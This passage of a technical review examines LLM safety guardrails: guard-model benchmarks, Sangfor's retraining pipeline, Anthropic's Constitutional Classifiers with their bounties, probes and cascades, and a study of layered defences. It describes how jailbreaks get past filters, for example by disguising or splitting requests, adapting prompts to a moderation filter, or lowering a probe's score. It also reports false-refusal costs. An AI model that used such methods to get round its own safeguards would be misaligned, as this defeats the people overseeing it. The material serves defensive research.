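PromptGuard's result may be due to how Xin and colleagues used it. They added its jailbreak and prompt injection scores, even though an instruction that would be suspicious in a document is normal in a user's message.

The conclusion still holds without PromptGuard. For every combination of attack and target model, o3 missed both the prompt and the response in at most 9% of attempts. But by the same reasoning as for two guards, a service that let any one of the five remaining filters block would refuse 14% to 43% of these harmless requests. The requests were deliberately difficult, such as one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, so the rates for everyday traffic should be lower.

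The filters also differed in speed and price. Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds per sample, while o3 took about 7 seconds and cost one cent. The paper also gives these times in milliseconds, but seconds are more plausible. Some other figures contain errors. For ReNeLLM on GPT-4 Turbo, the paper reports that Llama Guard flagged 92% of the prompts, yet 21% of the attempts passed both checks. If 92% were flagged, at most 8% could have passed both.

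These results suggest that success rates measured on an unguarded model greatly overstate how well existing attacks would work on a guarded service. But researchers developed these attacks without a guard to overcome, so the low pass rates may also overstate the protection. Xin and colleagues tested this by having TAP keep revising each prompt until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate against the filtered system rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter. The average number of rounds increased only from 2.0 to 3.4.

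### Comparing current guard models

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares open guards, OpenAI's moderation API and two general models. The company made the benchmark with Nvidia, whose Nemotron guards were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. It found that some guards caught more harmful prompts but blocked more harmless ones, and that no guard was best for every use.

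The benchmark has 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and covers only the input position. Guards receive an F1 score on each dataset, and the headline result is the average of the three. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are, so F1 does too. A guard that flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Its F1 would be 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic, and below 0.04 if one prompt in a thousand were harmful. A high F1 on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how many flags would be right in use.

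The ranking also changes with the dataset. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on public benchmarks and on new threats from live traffic. The table gives the guards' F1 scores as percentages.

| Guard | Aegis | XSTest | OpenAI's test set | S-Eval | Territorial misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.2 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
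| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.5 | 90.1 | 68.3 | 85.1 | 21.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.8 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 85.7 | 92.6 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 10.6 |
| Sangfor 1.7B, latest version | 88.5 | 82.7 | 76.8 | 94.7 | 99.1 |

Of these guards, Llama Guard 3 did best on OpenAI's test set and worst on Aegis. Language explains part of the variation, since some of the tests include Chinese, and differences in policy probably explain much of the rest. The last column covers false claims about territorial sovereignty, a category that Meta's policy doesn't include. A guard whose policy allows these claims is working as intended when it lets them through, although Ming and colleagues call the low scores real blind spots. A fairer test would have added the category to the policy of each guard that takes a policy as input.

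### Retraining a guard on its failures

The Sangfor guard in the table is a commercial product of Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that employs some of the researchers. It screens customers' live traffic, and since April 2026 a system called SESG has retrained it whenever a new kind of attack or harmful content gets through. Ming and colleagues describe the process in August 2026:

1. **Find a failure.** Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests and published research. Software also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that are unusually far in meaning from the training data. A person must confirm each threat.
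2. **Write examples.** Language models generate about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new type of harm, the harmless ones cover the same topic, so the guard can't simply learn to block the topic.
3. **Select the difficult ones.** The current guard judges each example eight times. SESG keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones.
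4. **Retrain and test.** SESG trains a new guard from the base model on all the data collected so far. It releases the guard if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise it trains the guard further or generates new examples.

The easy examples are included to correct a bias in the difficult ones. Before retraining, the guard caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, so most of its errors there were on harmful examples. With role-play prompts, it mostly erred on harmless ones, blocking 67% of them while catching 97% of the harmful ones. After retraining, it caught 99% of the gambling requests and 98% of the harmful role-play prompts, with false alarms below 2% for both. When SESG trained on the difficult examples alone, F1 was 8 to 9 points lower.

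Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and Sangfor's staff took over. Across six updates, the guard's scores on the public benchmarks stayed about the same or improved.

The high scores on new threats partly result from the release rule, since SESG doesn't release a version that scores below 95%. Better evidence comes from three sets of published jailbreaks that the researchers reproduced separately, on which the latest version scored between 92% and 97%. However, these jailbreaks use techniques that SESG had trained the guard to recognise, so the scores don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar technique.

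The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices the threat, when the attack still works. SESG only handles single requests and single exchanges, so it would not learn from an attack spread over several turns. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step partly because an attacker could otherwise send misleading traffic to corrupt the guard's training data.

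## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons from Claude, its family of language models. This purpose is narrower than that of Llama Guard, which covers a wide range of harms. Anthropic assumes that an amateur would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon. The classifiers are therefore meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, rather than tricks that get one answer.

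### Training data from a written constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution. The paper's example constitution, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with getting round export controls and suppliers' checks. It allows school chemistry, household chemicals and the chemistry of cooking. It also has the classifiers let through harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as phishing and ransomware, leaving those to Claude's own refusals.

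Language models then turn the constitution into training data:

1. A model without refusal training writes prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors.

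To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new training data. The constitution's list of allowed content matters as much as its list of forbidden content. Adding examples generated from the allowed list improved jailbreak detection by more than 40%, because the classifiers learned to distinguish forbidden content from similar allowed content. They could then catch more attacks at the same false refusal rate.

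### Stopping a response midway

Like Llama Guard, the input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt and classifies it. It is also trained to block prompts that set up a code, because the output classifier might not be able to read a coded answer.

The output classifier reads only the response. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the service stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. The user can therefore read the response as Claude writes it.

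Each training example has one label y for the whole response, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The classifier has to predict this label from every partial response, so the loss adds up its errors at all positions:

loss = λ · L + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the response is harmful, and BCE is −ln p_t for a harmful response and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. L is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which limits overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

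In use, one high score ends the response, whatever the later scores would have been. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted p_t to be the highest score so far. But with that rule, only the highest-scoring token affects each update, which can make training unstable. They start with the plain score s_t and shift gradually to the maximum:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

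In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 responses only after they had given harmful information.

### Three tests of the first system

Anthropic tested three versions of the first system, and their results are easy to confuse.

| | Prototype | Chemical-weapons version | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
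| Attackers | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 generated jailbreaks | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours |
| Result | No report passed all ten questions | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Four participants passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | No figure |

Anthropic invited 405 people to test the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and told them how the system worked. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten set questions. A language model graded each answer against points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers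 had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report passed more than five. The estimate of over 3,000 hours comes from usage logs and participants' own accounts. Its central value is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, so its resistance is little evidence of how well a usable system would resist jailbreaks. The grading was also imperfect. Some of the best-scoring reports contained questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, or very long answers that gained points through length. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts, only about 16% worked even on a model without refusal training. The rate fell to 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with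 both classifiers.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, because one that worked on only some of them would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions, so a jailbreak that worked on nine of the ten could have met their definition and still failed the test.

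Their reason for caring less about partial jailbreaks is that making a weapon takes many steps. In a simple model, an amateur completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best participant's results, they assume that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half for the rest. The average chance per step is then

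0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

For a task with 50 steps, the chance of completing them all is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, without the classifiers and 0.77^50, or about two in a million, with them. For ten steps, the chance falls only from 60% to 7%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody asks again after a bad answer, so the reduction for 50 steps is at best an illustration, as Sharma and colleagues say.

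### The cost of the version meant for use

The fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% was measured on the chemical-weapons version, which used smaller classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompts combined known jailbreaks with ciphers, translations and rewording, and a large subset used changes absent from the training data. Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset while limiting false refusals. If they also tested on this dataset, the 4.4% somewhat understates how often jailbreaks would succeed on new prompts.

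The classifiers added 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's post about the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The narrow subject helps keep the figure low. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Chemists would notice the classifiers more than other users would. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 1.5% in an easier test.

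The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, based on Anthropic's prices per token. An average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so nearly all of the added cost came from the input classifier.

Anthropic opened the public demonstration on 3 February 2025 and closed it a week later. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Participants could check whether an answer was good enough with an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal use it could update them after a successful attack.

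### Reading the response together with the prompt

Many of the successful attacks in the demonstration disguised the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains why separate input and output classifiers are vulnerable to this. A prompt can split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the input classifier may not connect. The response can then use innocent words whose real meaning appears only in the prompt, which the output classifier never reads.

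Disguises have a drawback for the attacker, because they make the target model less capable. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on the hardest part of GPQA from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt before Claude responds, then keeps checking the prompt and response together as Claude writes. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the response starts to put them together, and an innocent word in the response is more suspicious when read with the prompt that redefined it. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because Anthropic's existing input classifiers also worked well on whole exchanges.

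In new bounties, participants tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions past both designs. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets at least half of an unguarded model's score on six or more of the questions. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 and one of the 2 worked on all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the paper, mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, probably the one from the demonstration.

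The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers, because it used a larger model to read the responses.

### Sending only suspicious traffic to the costly classifier

A single large classifier has to read every exchange, though nearly all are harmless. A cascade puts a cheaper classifier in front, and only what it flags goes on to the larger one. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and a share r of the traffic goes on, the average cost is

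c₁ + r · c₂

Anthropic's first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second stage would use alone, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that average. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, but an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests.

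Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all the questions in detail, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks against the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Probes inside the target model

The first stage was still expensive because it ran a separate language model on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the activations Claude computes anyway when it processes text. After each token t, the software joins the activations from all of Claude's layers into one long vector ψ_t and computes

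z_t = W · ψ_t + b

The weights W and the constant b come from training, and a higher z_t means harm is more likely. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

As with the output classifier, the training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify them while they are incomplete. A harmful response and a harmless one may share an innocent opening. Ordinary training would then push the probe towards giving that opening a 50% probability of harm.

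Two changes address this. First, the researchers average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the error at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

where z̄_t is the averaged score. If the score is −4 in the opening and 4 in the harmful passage, each position in the harmful passage counts about 3,000 times as much, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the passages that look most suspicious, which are the ones likely to cause a false alarm.

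On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes.

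Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate Claude's text more easily than its activations. The test on old exchanges does not show whether this is true, because the people who wrote those attacks were not trying to fool a probe.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the decision depends on both scores:

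z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

### Results for the second system

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system with the three earlier designs. In the cost column, 100 is the cost of their new implementation of the separate classifiers.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
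| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers add less computation. Anthropic puts the increase at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% in the first paper.

The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against its new implementation of the first design, which had a rate of 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. The 0.05% figure comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the final system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. It covers everything the system flagged, so it would include any real attacks,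 although Anthropic's post describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. One discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the discoveries were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the 0.0187 measured for the separate classifiers. Conditions also changed between tests. Participants who attacked the last two designs had practice questions with grading guides and a top reward of $35,000, which probably made vulnerabilities easier to find.

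### How much outsiders have checked

Anthropic itself measured the refusal rates, the compute overhead and the fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. Outsiders can't easily repeat these measurements, because the traffic and the classifiers are private. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat experiments. The bounty participants came from outside the company, though Anthropic chose the questions and ran the grading.

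Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested several versions more independently. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they had access to internal documents, live classifier scores and models without safeguards. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the architecture instead of just blocking that attack. They also found that a false claim of human review could get text past early classifiers. AISI confirms the collaboration but refers readers to Anthropic's post for details.

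These findings predate the final system, and an automated attack followed in February 2026. Later work by Anthropic also suggests that hours of human effort are a poor measure of security. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared an automated red-teaming system with human bounty submissions against three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. On eight questions per generation, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic has not yet published the details, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from inside knowledge of the classifiers.

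### What the classifiers don't cover

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says they target extended help with CBRN weapons, and are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Other kinds of harm need other safeguards, such as the cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic later launched with Claude Fable 5. The 0.05% refusal rate is therefore for classifiers that cover only a few subjects, and a system that covered as many harms as Llama Guard would probably refuse more requests.

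Anthropic exempts certain users from the classifiers. It also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the live system missed.

Software errors can open gaps too. During the prototype test, an apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had raised an alarm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much larger gap that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, when the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. According to a report carried by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

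## A seven-layer stack measured: do the layers fail together?

A second defence adds protection only if it stops attacks that get past the first. Anthropic found that its probe and its Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, but people who argue for stacking defences usually just assume this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the assumption mathematically. If layer i misses an attack with probability m_i and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all n layers with probability m_1 · m_2 · … · m_n.

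Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether defences fail together by putting seven of them around the same target model, including a guard model, a smoothing defence and two activation probes. The study first appeared in August 2026, and the figures here come from its revised version except where noted.

They start from an identity for two layers that read the same prompts. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of attack prompts that get past each layer, and let ρ be the correlation between the layers' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently. The share that gets past both is

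p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

If two layers each leak 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get through both. If their failures are correlated at ρ = 0.6, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. The second layer then stops 36% of the attacks that get through the first, compared with 90% if the layers were independent.

### Three measures of joint failure

The identity needs both layers to read the same prompt, but an adaptive attacker writes different prompts for different defences. An experiment that attacks each layer separately and then compares which requests got through therefore doesn't measure ρ. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measures:

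- Co-vulnerability is the extent to which the same harmful requests get past each layer when the attacker tailors the prompts to each layer separately.
- Co-failure is the extent to which layers fail on the same prompt.
- The residual is the share of requests that get a harmful answer when the attacker targets the assembled stack.

Suppose a service combines a filter for odd-looking text with a guard that checks for harmful meaning. An attacker might get every request past the filter with fluent prompts, and every request past the guard with coded ones, so co-vulnerability would be complete. But if the guard blocks all the fluent prompts and the filter blocks all the coded ones, there is no co-failure, because no prompt gets past both. The residual could still be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the attacker can find prompts that are both fluent and harmless-looking. It also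 depends on the order of the layers, since a layer that alters the prompt changes the input to later layers.

Even the study's first version missed this distinction. It described defences as failing on the same inputs, although the study had tailored different inputs to each.

### The stack and the attacks

The main target was Vicuna 7B. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because its safety training is weak, and they needed the defences to fail sometimes to measure whether the failures were correlated. They repeated the study on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. The harmful requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench.

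A prompt first went through a perplexity filter and a filter for unusual tokens. Two linear probes then read the target's activations, one early in the network and one in the middle. Next, Llama Guard 3 8B checked both the prompt and the response, and a system prompt primed the target to refuse. The last layer was SmoothLLM, which took a vote over four copies of the prompt, each with 10% of its characters swapped. For the filters and probes, the researchers chose thresholds that blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

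The main attack was an automated search for fluent prompts, with a median of 720 candidates per request. It used the target's token probabilities and accounted for the defence in place. The second attack used a language model to rewrite prompts in response to the target's replies, with a median of 24 candidates. Each attack ran three times with different random seeds, giving 300 attempts per defence. The table gives the results for Vicuna, with each layer tested alone. The false refusal rates are for 100 harmless prompts on topics similar to the harmful ones.

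| Defence | Search attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| SmoothLLM | 65% | 19% | 20% |

The search against each defence started from prompts it had already found for the undefended model, so it had more chances to succeed. This can push rates slightly above 74% even if the layer didn't help the attacker.

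### How much correlation there is without a defence

Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this alone makes any two defences appear to fail together. Suppose that half the requests are easy and half are hard, and that each of two layers lets through 90% of attacks on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones. For any given request, the two layers fail independently. Each layer lets through half of all attacks, but both fail on (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%, rather than the 25% given by multiplying their overall rates. The correlation between their failures is 0.64, even though the layers share no weakness.

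To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared repeated runs of the search attack on undefended Vicuna. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, for a mean of 0.620. A correlation between two layers suggests a common weakness only if it exceeds this baseline.

None of the 15 pairs of layers without Llama Guard clearly failed together more often than the baseline. Their co-vulnerability ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and five pairs were above the baseline, by at most 0.026. That excess is small given that the baseline estimates differ by up to 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair in a single run is 0.343 wide. The result was the same for the rewriting attack, where the baseline was 0.296 and one pair exceeded it by 0.030.

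The researchers also fitted a model in which each defence d has a strength and each request i has a difficulty:

log odds of success = α_d + u_i

In this model, defences fail independently on any given request, so any correlation comes from differences in request difficulty. The model predicts an average correlation of 0.487 for the 15 pairs, or 83% of the observed 0.585. A second method, which controls for how often each request succeeded without a defence, attributes 71% of the correlation to difficulty.

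The correlation between layers is near 0.6, so they are not independent. But if that correlation comes mostly from the difficulty of the requests, replacing one layer with a different kind would not remove it.

The six pairs with Llama Guard had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, which looks like useful diversity but is mostly a result of the guard's low leakage. When p1 is smaller than p2, the correlation can't exceed

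√(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

This maximum is 0.11 for the guard's 3% and the perplexity filter's 72%. The measured value was 0.110, so nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

### Layers that block nothing

To measure co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every layer the same 800 prompts, 100 from the search against each defence and 100 from the search against undefended Vicuna. Llama Guard blocked 786 prompts, the middle probe blocked 30, and the unusual-token filter blocked 7. The perplexity filter and the early probe blocked none, so they had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison.

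This also weakens the co-vulnerability result. Attacking a layer that blocks almost nothing is effectively attacking the undefended model again, so pairs of such layers were bound to show about the baseline correlation. The study provides little evidence on whether two effective layers would share weaknesses, because only one layer was very effective against the search attack.

A layer can also block many prompts without adding protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

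### The guard against the smoothing defence

The search attack succeeded 74% of the time on undefended Vicuna, 65% with SmoothLLM and 3% with Llama Guard. SmoothLLM's improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). SmoothLLM helped more against prompts that the attacker had not tailored to it. Of the prompts from one search against undefended Vicuna, 76% worked without a defence, 54% with SmoothLLM and 1% with Llama Guard.

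The guard refused slightly more harmless prompts than SmoothLLM, 26% compared with 20%. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look risky, it refused 35% and SmoothLLM refused 31%. These increases are small given how many more attacks the guard stopped. However, the guard added a lot of compute here because it has more parameters than the model it protected.

Using more than four copies might not have helped SmoothLLM, since the vote makes the likelier outcome even more likely and most of these attacks worked. On Llama 2, the search against SmoothLLM succeeded in 50% of attempts, and the search against the undefended model in 15%. Most of that difference came from the prompts, because searching for ones that survive random changes had produced stronger jailbreaks in general. In a check on one run, 42% of the prompts tailored to SmoothLLM worked on Llama 2 with no defence,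 and 53% worked with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM gave no measurable protection on this model, whereas the guard let through about 1% of attacks.

The rewriting attack removed the guard's advantage on Vicuna. It got past the guard in 19% of attempts, six times as often as the search attack, while using a thirtieth as many candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard classified the search attack's prompts as jailbreak attempts but the rewritten requests as harmless. The guard also checked the responses, so either it missed harmful answers or the judge counted some harmless ones as harmful.

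They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of the rewriting attempts failed against it, but 78% failed with no defence. The attack succeeded 58 times in 300 with the guard and 67 times without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. SmoothLLM did as well as the guard, allowing 56 successful attacks, and the refusal-priming prompt did best, allowing 22. If the rewriting attack also started from prompts that had worked on the undefended model, these figures understate how much the defences helped. Even so, anyone who had used the search results to pick a single layer would have chosen one that did little against the rewriting attack.

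### Why an accurate probe blocked none of the attacks

The middle probe looked like a good detector on plain requests. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.93. At its chosen threshold, it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they had no jailbreak, but none of the 300 prompts from the search attack.

Rewriting a request as a jailbreak through the search lowered its probe score by 66.4 points on average. The probe blocked none of the attack prompts, because the highest score among them was −10.5 and the blocking threshold was −5.2. AUROC measures how well the probe separates the prompts in the test, but an attacker can search for other prompts that score below the threshold.

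The search got past the probe partly because it could check each candidate against it. But prompts from the search on undefended Vicuna, which was run without the probe, got past it almost as easily. The probe lowered their success rate only from 76% to 75%. It had apparently learned to recognize plainly worded harmful requests, which the fluent jailbreaks no longer resembled.

The early probe was worse. Its AUROC was 0.64 for separating harmful from harmless prompts but 0.87 for separating two collections of harmless prompts, so it responded more to subject or style than to harm. The middle probe also picked up such differences, with an AUROC of 0.79 on the two harmless collections. This may be why the threshold that blocked about 1% of ordinary instructions blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

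The same failure would not necessarily affect the probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which also monitors the response and works with a second classifier. Still, the failure shows that a good score on plain prompts is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

### Attacking the whole stack

A developer might predict how many requests would get past a stack by attacking each layer separately and counting the requests that succeeded against every layer. The table compares this prediction with the results of the search attack on the whole stack, again for Vicuna.

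| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity and unusual-token filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual-token filter and SmoothLLM | 59% | 66% | 65% |

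None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack beat its best layer by 7 percentage points, but the predicted gain was 17. The full stack let through 7 attacks in 300 and the guard alone let through 9, a difference too small to show that the other layers helped.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers. Much of it probably has a simpler cause. The prediction counts a request only if every separate search succeeded, and a search sometimes fails by bad luck. Two runs against undefended Vicuna, each with 74% success and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on

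0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of requests. The same method would therefore predict 67% for a stack with no defences in it, when a single run gets 74%. That gap of 7 points is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs.

The error can also go the other way. In the study's first version, the separate results for six layers predicted a 19% attack success rate, but the search on the assembled stack found no working prompt for any of the 100 requests. The researchers had set the thresholds on the same harmless prompts they used for testing, which made the unusual-token filter much stricter. With thresholds set on other data, attacks on that filter alone succeeded 64% of the time instead of 35%. The search may also have improved between versions. A developer relying on the first result would have thought the six-layer stack nearly unbreakable.

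### Layers that refuse more together than apart

False refusals can be predicted similarly, by counting the harmless prompts that at least one layer refuses when tested alone. For the seven layers on Vicuna, the prediction was 60%, but the stack refused 83% of the 100 prompts, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. On OR-Bench, the prediction was 90%, and the stack refused 398 of 400 prompts (99.5%).

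There was no search, so bad luck in one can't explain this gap. Some layers change how the target responds instead of just blocking prompts. The target may answer a question under the refusal-priming prompt alone and under SmoothLLM alone, but refuse when it gets the priming prompt together with SmoothLLM's altered copies of the question.

A service that used only the guard would have let through 3% of the search attacks, compared with 2% for the full stack, and refused 26% of harmless prompts instead of 83%. Without the guard, the stack still refused 82% of harmless prompts. The guard therefore provided nearly all the protection against the search attack, while the other six layers caused most of the false refusals.

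That comparison favours the guard because it uses the attack that the guard handled best. A stack might be more worthwhile against the rewriting attack, since the refusal-priming prompt and the guard may stop different attempts. The whole-stack results cover only the search attack, so they don't show whether it would be.

### Stronger models and other kinds of layer

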